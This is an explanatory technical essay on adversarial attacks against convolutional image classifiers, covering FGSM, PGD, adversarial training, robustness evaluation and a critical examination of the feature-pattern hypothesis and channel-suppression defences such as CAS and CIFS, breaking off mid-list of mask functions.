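# Feature patterns and adversarial vulnerability in image classifiers: the hypothesis, the evidence and the training constraints

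## What does an attack on an image classifier change?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "truck". A common kind is the convolutional neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose constants, called weights, come from training on many thousands of labelled pictures. These networks classify ordinary photographs well, but someone who knows the weights can make a network mislabel a photograph by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that making such pictures takes little computation, and that the network often gives the wrong label with high confidence.

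An attacker changes only the image's pixels. The network's weights stay the same, so any change in its internal activity comes from the changed pixels. According to one hypothesis, the classifier gives the wrong label because the pattern of activity in its internal layers goes wrong.

### From pixels to a label

Much of the research on the subject uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 pictures for training and 10,000 for testing. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. A picture is therefore a list of 3,072 numbers, which programs usually divide by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1.

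When a small residual network (ResNet) of the design in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) classifies a picture of a dog, its first layer applies 16 filters to the picture. Each filter is a block of 27 weights that covers a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in all three colours. The network multiplies the values in the patch by the weights, adds up the products, moves the filter along by one pixel and repeats. The sums form a 32 by 32 grid called a channel, with large values wherever the picture contains what the filter responds to, such as an edge between light and dark. The 16 channels together form a feature map of size 16 × 32 × 32 (channels, height, width).

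The next layer processes the sixteen channels in the same way that the first layer processed the three colours. Between layers, the network sets negative values to zero. Shortcuts, which give the design its name, add earlier maps back into later ones. Deeper layers produce more maps of smaller size, first 32 channels of 16 by 16 and then 64 channels of 8 by 8. These deeper channels tend to respond more to recognisable content than to edges.

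After the last convolution the network averages each channel over all its positions. If $f_{d,h,w}$ is the value of channel $d$ at height $h$ and width $w$, the average is

$$x_d = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{w=1}^{W} f_{d,h,w}.$$

This leaves 64 numbers, which together form that layer's latent feature. *Network In Network* (2013), which proposed the averaging, points out that it sums out the spatial information and so makes the network less sensitive to shifts in the object's position. A strong response in the top left corner counts the same as an equal one in the bottom right.

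A last linear layer turns the 64 averages into ten scores, one per class. Each score, or logit, is a weighted sum $z_k = \sum_d W_{kd}\,x_d + b_k$, where $W_{kd}$ is the weight of channel $d$ for class $k$ and $b_k$ is a constant. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

and the label is the class with the largest one. Suppose the logit for "dog" is 3, the logit for "cat" is 2 and the other eight are 0. Then "dog" gets 57% and "cat" 21%. Adding 5 to all ten logits would alter neither figure, since softmax depends only on the differences between them.

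Training usually measures error with the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the classifier gives to the true class $y$. In the dog example the loss is 0.57, and it would be 1.57 if the logits of "dog" and "cat" were swapped. Backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training then adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation can also compute the gradient for every pixel value. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixel values in the direction that raises the loss.

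### How small is small?

An attacker without limits could simply paste in a picture of a truck. Definitions therefore include a budget. In the version that Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, use, one starts from an image $x$ that the classifier labels correctly as $y$. An image $x'$ is an adversarial example if

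$$\arg\max_k z_k(x') \neq y, \qquad \|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon, \qquad x' \in [0,1]^n.$$

In words, the largest logit belongs to a wrong class, the total change stays within the budget $\varepsilon$, and $x'$ is still a valid picture. Researchers mostly measure the change with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which set up a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, uses the customary CIFAR-10 budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2.

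Under the ℓ∞ budget, an attacker can change a red value of 120 to anything between 112 and 128, and can shift all 3,072 values that far at once. The ℓ2 budget of 0.5 limits the combined size of the changes, so the attacker can shift every value by about 2.3 levels out of 255, or a single value by 127. Shifting every value by the full ℓ∞ budget produces a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, roughly three and a half times the ℓ2 budget. Robustness figures under the two budgets are therefore not comparable, and the ℓ∞ figure is usually lower.

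Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should not react to changes smaller than 1/255, because an 8-bit image file discards them. A budget of 8/255 is eight times as large, so it has to be justified on the ground that people would still give the picture the same label. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that attacks at 8/255 are unrealistically strong, since even simple detectors identify the altered pictures almost perfectly. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues concede that norm budgets match real threats poorly, but defend them because a network that fails under such a budget will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. That defence is probably sufficient when the question is why networks err at all.

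### How tiny changes add up

A classifier with no hidden layers shows how changing pixels by a few levels of brightness can change the answer from "dog" to "cat". Suppose it computes a single score from the 3,072 pixel values, $s = w^\top x + b$, and answers "dog" if $s$ is positive and "cat" if it is negative. Suppose also that every weight in $w$ is either $+0.01$ or $-0.01$, and that the picture has a score of 0.5.

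The attacker lowers each value with a positive weight by 8/255 and raises each value with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only $0.01 \times 8/255 \approx 0.0003$, but together the 3,072 changes lower it by 0.96, from 0.5 to about −0.46, and the answer becomes "cat". Changing each value by a little over four levels would have been enough to cross zero. Under the ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the attacker can lower the score by at most 0.28, so this picture keeps its label.

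If the changes are random instead, with a coin toss deciding whether each value goes up or down by 8/255, their effects mostly cancel and the score typically moves by less than 0.02. The attack moves the score further because each change matches the sign of its weight, so the effects add up. Goodfellow and colleagues worked out that for $n$ inputs with an average weight of size $m$, the aligned changes move the score by $\varepsilon m n$. This total grows with the number of pixels, while the change to each pixel stays as small as before.

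They also tried it on a real linear classifier, a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error of 1.6%. Aligned changes of 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1 raised the error to 99%, though people can still read digits altered by that much. From this and similar results, they concluded that deep networks are vulnerable mainly because they too behave largely linearly. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) lists two competing explanations: rare pockets in the space of images, and features that predict the label but are easy to reverse. The arithmetic of the example holds whichever explanation is right about deep networks.

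### FGSM and PGD

A deep network has no single list of weights on the pixels. Near any given picture, though, the gradient of the loss plays the part of one, and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues exploits this. The attacker runs the picture through the network, computes the loss for the true label, and uses backpropagation to find the gradient for each pixel value. Then every value moves by the full budget, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative:

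$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $L$ for the loss.

One long step relies on a gradient that may no longer be accurate by the end of the step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short ones and recomputes the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from a random point within the budget and repeat

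$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest point inside it. The earlier red value of 120 has a range of 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 125 and the step size is 2 levels, a positive gradient moves it to 127 and a second one to 129, which the projection cuts back to 128. If the gradient then turns negative, the value goes down to 126. The attack continues this way for 7, 20 or 100 steps, updating all 3,072 values at each step. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient itself, and the projection shrinks the whole change back to length 0.5 whenever it grows longer.

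Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers. They took this as a sign that gradient-based attacks would rarely find adversarial examples with much higher loss.

PGD can reduce an ordinary network's accuracy to zero. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Feature Pattern Consistency Constraint*, Hu, Ye and colleagues (2024) attacked WRN-28-10, a large residual network that classified 94.54% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, its accuracy fell to 0.00%.

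### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights and defences, and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker has only partial access and may, for example, be able to submit pictures and see the network's answers. In a common black-box method called transfer, the attacker trains a separate network, attacks it, and uses the resulting pictures on the real target, which works because different networks often make the same mistakes. Under the black-box attack that Hu and colleagues tried, the undefended WRN-28-10 had an accuracy of 0.03%.

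Carlini and colleagues observe that a network that withstands white-box attacks will also withstand black-box ones, but the reverse is not necessarily true. They therefore recommend judging defences in the white-box setting, in line with an old rule of cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret.

### Training a network to resist

The best-known defence is adversarial training, which builds the attack into the training. Mądry and colleagues write it as a minimum over a maximum:

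$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

The inner part finds the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most for the current weights. The outer part finds weights that keep the average of those worst losses low. In practice, the computer runs a few steps of PGD on each picture in a training batch, then updates the weights on the altered pictures with their true labels. With seven PGD steps, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments, each update takes roughly eight times as much computing as usual. FGSM takes less computing than PGD, but training with it did not work at this budget, because the network learned to classify the narrow set of pictures that FGSM produces and stayed defenceless against PGD.

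Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network gave these results at 8/255:

| Test images | Correct |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87.3% |
| FGSM, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a second adversarially trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a normally trained copy | 86.0% |

The network's 46% accuracy under attack is much better than zero, but its accuracy on unaltered images is lower than the 95.2% that a network of the same design reaches after normal training. The table also shows that measured robustness depends heavily on which network the attack images were made to fool. If the network were tested only on images made to fool a normally trained copy, it would look almost invulnerable.

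Adversarial training takes extra computation and lowers accuracy on ordinary images, so some researchers have looked for robustness without it. Hu and colleagues use the term "clean training" for methods that generate no adversarial examples and work on unaltered images, sometimes with random noise added. Their own method, the Feature Pattern Consistency Constraint, is one example. Clean training differs from normal training, which isn't designed to make a classifier robust.

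### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is ideally the share it would classify correctly under every change within the budget, but nobody can check every change for networks of realistic size. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. Croce and colleagues stress that this gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A network that classifies an image correctly after 20 steps of PGD may misclassify it under a better attack, so if the reported figure is 60%, the true figure is at most 60%. A weak attack can therefore make a defence look more robust than it is.

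The classic way for this to go wrong is gradient masking, where the gradients vanish or point the attack in the wrong direction although adversarial examples still exist. Multiplying every logit in the dog example by 1,000 changes no label, but the probability of "dog" now rounds to exactly 1, the gradient of the loss becomes zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model with nearly this defect, and PGD gave a far more accurate estimate of its robustness once they divided the logits by a constant. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists some warning signs, such as one-step attacks that succeed more often than iterative ones, or black-box attacks that succeed more often than white-box ones.

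AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein proposed as a minimum test for any new defence, guards against some of these failures by combining four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, the third searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. AutoAttack is still used regularly, for instance in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026).

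An attacker designs an adaptive attack against a particular defence, with full knowledge of how that defence works. Carlini and colleagues regard adaptive attacks as the most important part of any evaluation, because existing attacks were tuned for older defences and may fail against a new one for accidental reasons. If a network's robustness depends on its internal activations, for example, an attacker might drop the cross-entropy loss and choose the pixel changes that push those activations furthest from the values the defence is meant to maintain.

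## What would it mean for an internal feature pattern to be correct?

Hu and colleagues start from a classifier's last layer, which produces the logits. The network classifies an image as a dog whenever the logit for "dog" is larger than the other nine, whatever the actual values are. The researchers call the relative sizes of the logits a feature pattern, and they propose that earlier layers have such patterns too. Each class would have its own pattern at each layer, and the network would label an image correctly only when the image's pattern resembles that of its true class. An attack would succeed by strengthening features that interfere with the true class and weakening those critical to it, until the pattern no longer matches.

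### From activations to a pattern

For a convolutional layer, the first step is to take the latent feature $x = (x_1, \dots, x_D)$, the averages of its $D$ channels over all positions. A fully connected layer, in which every unit takes input from all the units of the layer before, has no positions, so its activations serve as they are. The second step is a z-score:

$$p_d = \frac{x_d - \bar{x}}{\sigma(x) + \tau}, \qquad \bar{x} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} x_d, \qquad \sigma(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}(x_d - \bar{x})^2}.$$

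Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the entries, $\sigma(x)$ is their standard deviation, and $\tau$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The published formula for $\sigma$ doesn't square the deviations, so it would give zero for every image, but Hu and colleagues use the word "z-score", so they almost certainly mean the usual standard deviation.

Take a layer with only four channels, and ignore $\tau$:

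| Latent feature | Mean | Standard deviation | Feature pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0) |
| (4, 2, 0, 2) | 2 | 1.41 | (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0) |
| (1.5, 1, 0, 1.5) | 1 | 0.61 | (0.82, 0, −1.63, 0.82) |

Doubling every entry of (2, 1, 0, 1) gives (4, 2, 0, 2), and adding 5 to every entry gives (7, 6, 5, 6). Both have the same pattern as the original. The vector (1.5, 1, 0, 1.5) has a different pattern because its first channel is no longer larger than its fourth.

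### The class pattern

The class pattern $d_y$ is the reference for class $y$ at a given layer. Hu and colleagues measure how far an image is from it with the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences over all channels, and they state their hypothesis as

$$\|p - d_y\|_1 = \sum_{d=1}^{D} |p_d - d_{y,d}| \to 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad y = \arg\max_k z_k.$$

As the distance between a latent feature and the pattern of its true class goes to zero, the network gives the right label. If the class pattern for "dog" were (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0), the first two latent features in the table would be at distance 0 from it and the last would be at distance 1.63.

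The paper obtains class patterns in two ways. For an illustration, it averages the patterns of the ten images in a class that the network classifies correctly with the highest probabilities. In its training method, the class patterns are parameters learned along with the weights. An average describes the features a network already produces, whereas a learned pattern is a target that training pulls the features towards, so evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

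Under the formula, a correct pattern is sufficient for a correct label. But when Hu and colleagues introduce the idea in prose, they posit that predictions are correct only when the pattern is correct, which makes a correct pattern necessary. A defence relies on sufficiency, because it is meant to secure the label by securing the pattern. Necessity is much harder to believe, because it would mean that every image with a deviant pattern gets a wrong label.

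At the last layer, the pattern of the logits always determines the label, because subtracting a mean and dividing by a positive number never changes which entry is largest. Hu and colleagues compare the class pattern at this layer to a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other. With ten classes, the z-score turns this vector into 3 for "dog" and −0.33 for each of the others. Another class must close a gap of 3.33 to overtake "dog", so any logit pattern at a distance below 3.33 gives the right label. A match this close is sufficient but not necessary. The picture with logits of 3 for "dog", 2 for "cat" and 0 for the rest is at a distance of 3.6, and the network still labels it correctly. If "dog" and "cat" swap logits, the distance grows to 5.5 and the label becomes "cat".

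### Two pictures of dogs

No such argument is available at earlier layers, and Hu and colleagues support the extension with a single figure. It shows only the first ten dimensions of the fully connected layer just before the logits in VGG-16, an older convolutional design. The figure compares the class pattern for "dog", averaged from the ten most confident images, with the patterns of two "dog" images they picked at random from CIFAR-10, one classified correctly and one misclassified. The correctly classified image's pattern follows the class pattern closely, while the misclassified image's pattern departs from it.

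Hu and colleagues do not say that the misclassified image was attacked. It may well be an ordinary mistake, since their normally trained VGG-16 misclassifies about 7% of unaltered test images. Two images also cannot establish a regularity across classes, layers and attacks. The deviation is unsurprising at this layer because the logits are weighted sums of its activations. An image that gets the wrong label must therefore differ in these activations, in a way that affects the logits, from images that the network confidently classifies as dogs. Hu and colleagues concede that their approach has experimental support but no theoretical backing.

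### Equal patterns with different labels

The z-score removes the mean and scale of a latent feature, and the rest of the network may depend on both. Suppose the network predicts "dog" when the margin, the logit for "dog" minus the largest other logit, is positive. Suppose also that this margin is $x_1 - 3$, where the −3 comes from the biases in the last layer. The margin is then −1 for the latent feature (2, 1, 0, 1) and +1 for (4, 2, 0, 2). If both images show dogs, the network misclassifies the first, even though their patterns are identical and so equally close to any class pattern.

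Removing the biases does not solve the problem. With a margin of $x_1 - 1.9\,x_2$, the latent feature (2, 1, 0, 1) has a margin of +0.1 and (3, 2, 1, 2) has a margin of −0.8, although they also share a pattern. Adding the same amount to every channel of an inner layer can therefore change the label, whereas adding it to every logit never does.

With the same margin, a label can also flip when the pattern hardly moves. If the second channel of (2, 1, 0, 1) rises from 1 to 1.06, the margin falls from 0.1 to −0.014 and the label is no longer "dog", although the pattern moves by only 0.13. If the fourth channel rises from 1 to 5 instead, the pattern moves by 3.9 but the label doesn't change, because this margin gives the fourth channel no weight. The L1 distance counts all channels equally, but a trained classifier need not weight them equally.

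These examples show what is possible, but not how often it happens in trained networks. But attacks on real networks do change the size of features. In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured the average feature of each class in the last hidden layer, relative to the average over all classes. These class averages had nearly equal lengths for clean training images but unequal lengths for attacked images.

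A weaker version of the hypothesis is still true. If the mean and standard deviation stay fixed, and the class pattern itself produces the right label with some margin, then every pattern close enough to the class pattern also produces the right label, because a network's logits change continuously with its activations. How close a pattern must be depends on the margin and the weights. In the example above, a distance of 0.13 was already too large.

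### Where a feature appears

The pattern also doesn't record where in a channel the values occur, because it is built from channel averages. For example, a 2 by 2 channel with the value 8 in the top left corner and 0 elsewhere has an average of 2. Moving the 8 to the top right corner, or spreading it out as a 2 in every position, changes neither the average nor the pattern.

At the last convolutional layer of the ResNet described earlier, this averaging loses nothing that the logits depend on, because the network itself averages there before computing them. Earlier layers pass on their full grids. Suppose that a filter in the next layer subtracts the right-hand value in the top row from the left-hand one. The result is 8 if the 8 is on the left and −8 if it is on the right, and the network then sets the −8 to zero. An attack could therefore change where features appear, and so what later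 layers compute, without changing the pattern that Hu and colleagues define. Extending the hypothesis to spatial arrangement would require a different measure, such as one that compares feature maps position by position.

### Do wrong labels go with deviant patterns?

The hypothesis combines three claims that each need separate evidence: deviant patterns accompany wrong predictions, the deviation causes the wrong prediction, and training that keeps the pattern stable makes a network robust.

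For the claim that errors and deviations go together, it is not enough to find that attacks alter internal activity. The networks in question are feedforward, which means that signals pass from layer to layer without loops. Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and unmasking feature-level vulnerabilities of CNNs to adversarial perturbations*, write such a network as $g(x) = g_B(g_A(x))$, where $g_A$ runs from the image to some chosen layer and $g_B$ from that layer to the logits. If the clean and the attacked image produced the same activations at the chosen layer, $g_B$ would return the same logits for both. A changed label therefore implies changed activations at every complete layer, whatever the true explanation of adversarial examples is. (In a residual network the layers inside a block are not complete in this sense, because a shortcut carries information around them.)

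A real test would compute the distance to the class pattern for many images of every class, at several layers, using images that were not used to build the class patterns. It would compare attacked images with ordinary mistakes and with images containing random noise of the same size as the attack, since noise also changes activations but usually doesn't change the predicted label. Su and colleagues found that adding noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 to CIFAR-10 training images barely disturbed how the features of normally trained networks cluster by class in the last hidden layer, whereas PGD with a budget of 8/255 destroyed the clustering.

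Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) named this clustering neural collapse in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. When training continues long after the network classifies every training image correctly, the last hidden features of each class gather ever more tightly around their average, and the network comes to assign each image to the class with the nearest average. Each class then has something close to a pattern, and deviation from that pattern is almost automatically linked to error, because a wrong label means that the image's features lie nearer to the average of a wrong class.

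There are two reasons to treat this with caution. First, these class averages keep the overall size that the z-score removes, so they are not class patterns as Hu and colleagues define them. Second, the collapse occurs on training images, whereas robustness is measured on test images. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that the collapse does not hold on CIFAR-10 test images for a ResNet-18.

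Earlier layers fit the claim less well. Su and colleagues classified attacked images by the nearest class average in the early layers of normally trained networks. This got about 40% of them right, although the attack had reduced the full network's accuracy to zero. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, trained a linear probe (a small classifier) on the activations of each layer of a 152-layer ResNet, keeping the network's own weights fixed. They attacked 128 images at 8/255, each towards a wrong class they chose. The attack lowered the probes' accuracy only slightly, except in the layers nearest the output, and the probability of the chosen wrong class rose only there.

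An attack can produce a wrong label without giving the image the pattern of a wrong class at every layer. It may shift early features too little to move them into another class, and later layers may then amplify the shift. In that case, some deviation is present at every layer but is hard to distinguish from the normal differences between images. The probes also suggest that a correct label does not require the true class's pattern at every layer. They are less accurate on clean images in early layers than in late ones, so some images that the full network classifies correctly do not yet look like their true class in the early layers.

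Where the deviation appears depends partly on what the attacker targets. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked the probe of a middle layer, its accuracy fell to zero, but the accuracy of the probes of early and late layers fell much less. Measurements of attacks on the final label may therefore be of little use for predicting the effects of attacks on other layers.

### Does the deviation cause the error?

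A deviation can accompany an error without causing it. Coppola and Lee argue that measuring how strongly each channel reacts to an attack shows only correlation, and that finding a cause requires an intervention. They replace chosen first-layer channels of the clean image with those of the attacked image. Under one attack, replacing three of the 16 channels is enough to ruin a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy.

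In activation patching, the researcher usually copies activations from the run on the clean image into the run on the altered one and checks whether the original answer returns. Patching can also transfer a wrong answer. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), copying one object's middle-layer activation from the run on a picture with two objects into the run on a picture with one changed an object-counting network's answer from 1 to 2. As the title suggests, a network does not always use the information that a probe can extract from a layer. The probes of Fort and Lakshminarayanan may therefore detect a dog in activations that have little influence on the label.

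Patching must be selective to prove anything. Replacing a complete layer with its clean values must restore the clean label, for the same reason that a changed label implies a changed layer. *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (2026) uses this as a check on its procedure. Restoring a complete layer brought back the original label in 100% of the cases where an alteration had changed it. Restoring only one of two parallel branches was less reliable. Among alterations that had happened to correct a wrong label, it brought back the wrong label in 68 to 79% of cases, depending on the branch and the point of replacement.

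To test the pattern in particular, one could restore it and leave everything else as the attack left it. With $x'$ for the attacked latent feature and $p$ for the clean pattern, the repaired feature is

$$\tilde{x} = \bar{x}' + \sigma(x')\,p.$$

In the example where the second channel rose to 1.06, this repair brings the margin back from −0.014 to about +0.09, and the network classifies the image as "dog" again. In the example with the margin $x_1 - 3$, the repair has no effect because the pattern was already correct. The opposite repair, which restores the clean mean and standard deviation but keeps the attacked pattern, would be a good comparison. If restoring the pattern recovered most labels and restoring the mean and standard deviation recovered few, the causal claim would have strong support. In a convolutional layer, the experimenter must also choose how to distribute the correction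 over the positions, because the pattern fixes only the average of each channel.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, warns that a successful patch does not prove that the patched variable is the only cause, and that a failed patch does not prove it irrelevant. Patching may also create activations that no real image produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) constructs a small circuit in which adding the average difference between two classes flips the decision only by activating a unit that is inactive for every natural input. When the altered activations are moved back into the natural range, the flip disappears. Overwriting an image's features with an averaged class pattern could cause the same problem. The clean pattern of the same image is a safer replacement, though combining it with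 the attacked mean and standard deviation may still produce unnatural activations.

### Does holding the pattern make a network robust?

Testing the claim about training requires comparing networks trained with and without the constraint on patterns, under attacks designed against that constraint, and checking that the patterns stay in place during those attacks. Otherwise, a gain in robust accuracy might come from something else in the training, such as added noise. If robust accuracy doesn't improve, deviant patterns might still be causing the errors. Training might hold the patterns in place only on the images it uses, so an attacker could find other images within the perturbation budget where the patterns deviate.

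The normally trained networks of Su and colleagues had features packed tightly around their class averages on clean training images, but PGD still reduced accuracy on those same images to zero. Tight clustering of clean features in the last hidden layer is therefore not sufficient for robustness. This result does not refute the method of Hu and colleagues, because they constrain several layers at once and add noise and random channel selection during training. But it means the noise and channel selection have to contribute something that clustering alone does not.

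After adversarial training, the features are closer to what the hypothesis predicts. Su and colleagues found that the clean and attacked training images of a class then have the same average feature, though the attacked ones are more widely scattered around it. They also trained networks with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the probabilities a network gives to a clean image and to its attacked version. These networks were also robust, but their features did not collapse and were, by Su and colleagues' measures, about ten times further from full collapse than those of the other adversarially trained networks. A network can therefore resist attacks without gathering each class tightly around a single average.

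## Do attacks activate the wrong channels, and does correcting them help?

If an attack works by spoiling the pattern across channels, we should be able to identify the channels that go wrong, and a network that corrects them should make fewer errors under attack. Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) tried to identify and correct such channels with a method they call CAS, described in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) followed with Channel-wise Importance-based Feature Selection, in *CIFS*. Both methods add a correction to adversarial training.

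### Larger and more uniform activations

Bai and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, once normally and once adversarially. They averaged the activations of each of the 512 channels in the last hidden layer over its positions, for clean test images and for the same images attacked with 20 steps of PGD. In the normally trained networks, attacked images produced larger activations than clean ones. Adversarial training narrowed this gap by lowering the activations of attacked images.

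They also counted how often images of one class activated each channel, treating a channel as active if its value exceeded 1% of the largest value among all 512. In the normally trained ResNet-18, clean images activated some channels almost every time and others rarely. Attacked images activated the rarely used channels more often and the frequently used ones less often. Adversarial training brought the two counts closer together, but attacked images still activated many channels that clean images seldom use (roughly the 350th to the 500th in order of clean frequency). Thresholds of 0.5% and 5% gave similar counts. Attacks also made channel activity more even in a normally trained 152-layer ResNet, tested on 5,900 attacked dog photographs from ImageNet, a much larger image collection, though the attack budget was twice the usual one.

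Only the evenness matters for the hypothesis of Hu and colleagues, because their feature pattern doesn't depend on the overall scale of the activations but changes when activity spreads to other channels. Adversarial training removed most of the difference in scale but left part of the difference in evenness. This fits the hypothesis, but the counts mix images that the attack fooled with images that it didn't. Almost half the images withstand PGD in an adversarially trained network, and comparing the two groups there would be a better test of whether the leftover activity is associated with errors.

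### How CAS reweights channels

CAS adds a small linear classifier to a late layer of the network. This auxiliary classifier takes the channel averages $x_d$ and computes a score $\sum_d M_{dk}\,x_d$ for each class $k$. Bai and colleagues treat the weight $M_{dk}$ as the importance of channel $d$ to class $k$, and the network multiplies the whole channel by it before passing it on:

$$\tilde f_{d,h,w} = M_{dc}\, f_{d,h,w}.$$

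During training, $c$ is the true class. At test time the true class is unknown, so $c$ is the class that the auxiliary classifier predicts. A channel with a weight near zero is almost entirely suppressed.

The network and the auxiliary classifiers train together on PGD images. With CAS in $S$ layers, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{final}} + \frac{\beta}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} L_{\text{aux},s},$$

where each term is a cross-entropy and $\beta$ sets how much the auxiliary predictions count.

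For ResNet-18, CAS raised accuracy under PGD-20 (PGD with 20 steps) from 46.50% to 48.88%, and clean accuracy from 84.27% to 86.79%. When Bai and colleagues kept the auxiliary classifier and its loss but left out the multiplication, PGD-20 accuracy fell to 44.20%, so they concluded that the suppression itself produces the gain. Placing CAS in the second of the network's four blocks reduced clean accuracy to 71.89% and PGD-20 accuracy to 40.26%, perhaps because such early channels carry too little information about the class for the weights to be reliable.

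### Which channels count against the true class?

CAS learns importance weights, but Yan and colleagues object that it is not guaranteed to suppress the harmful channels. They define a channel's relevance to a class as the gradient of that class's logit with respect to the channel's activation. In the last hidden layer, the relevance of channel $d$ to class $k$ is the weight $W_{kd}$. A channel is positively relevant if its relevance is above zero and negatively relevant otherwise.

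They compared two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. Under PGD-20, the normally trained network had an accuracy of 0% and the adversarially trained one 46.6%. In the normally trained network, clean images mostly activated positively relevant channels, while attacked images amplified negatively relevant ones. Adversarial training brought the activations for clean and attacked images much closer, but attacked images still produced much higher activations in around 150 negatively relevant channels. In his doctoral thesis, *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms*, Yan (2022) adds that attacks leave positively relevant channels too weakly activated.

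Part of this finding follows from arithmetic. If an attack changes the last hidden activations by $\Delta x_d$ and turns the label from $y$ into $j$, then

$$\sum_d (W_{yd} - W_{jd})\,\Delta x_d < 0.$$

Any successful attack must weaken channels that favour the true class over the wrong one, or strengthen channels that do the opposite. But a single channel could turn the sum negative, so it is informative that attacks disturb so many channels and that some of this disturbance survives adversarial training.

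The adversarially trained network also did much better on some classes than others, correctly classifying 69.0% of attacked automobiles but only 16.7% of attacked cats. The most active channels for automobiles tended to be the most relevant ones, while the strongest activity for cats was in channels ranked about 26th to 125th by relevance. Yan and colleagues therefore proposed that a network would become more robust if it suppressed negatively relevant channels and activated the others in proportion to their relevance. Two classes are weak evidence that proportional activation would help, since cats and automobiles differ in many other ways.

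### How CIFS builds its mask

In layers before the last hidden layer, a channel's relevance depends on everything the later layers compute. Backpropagation could compute it, but training would then involve gradients of gradients, and still higher orders if several layers did this. CIFS instead estimates relevance with a probe, a small classifier that stands in for the later layers and is trained along with the network. Yan and colleagues used a linear probe for the last block of the ResNet-18 and a two-layer probe for the block before it.

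CIFS measures relevance to the probe's $k$ highest-scoring classes together. If $A_i$ is the probe's logit for class $i$, and $\delta_d$ is an amount added to channel $d$ at every position, then

$$g_d = \frac{\partial}{\partial \delta_d}\sum_{i \in \text{top-}k} A_i \,\Big|_{\delta = 0}.$$

The main experiments use $k = 2$. Under PGD-20, the adversarially trained ResNet-18 gave the true class the highest logit for 46.62% of images and one of the two highest for 71.71%. During training, the true class replaces the probe's top prediction.

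A mask function then turns each relevance into a non-negative multiplier. Yan and colleagues tried three:

$$\text{sigmoid: } \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha g_d}}, \qquad \text{softplus: } \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\!\left(1+e^{\alpha g_d}\right), \qquad \text{softmax: } \frac{e^{g_d/T}}{\sum_j e^{g_j/T}}.$$

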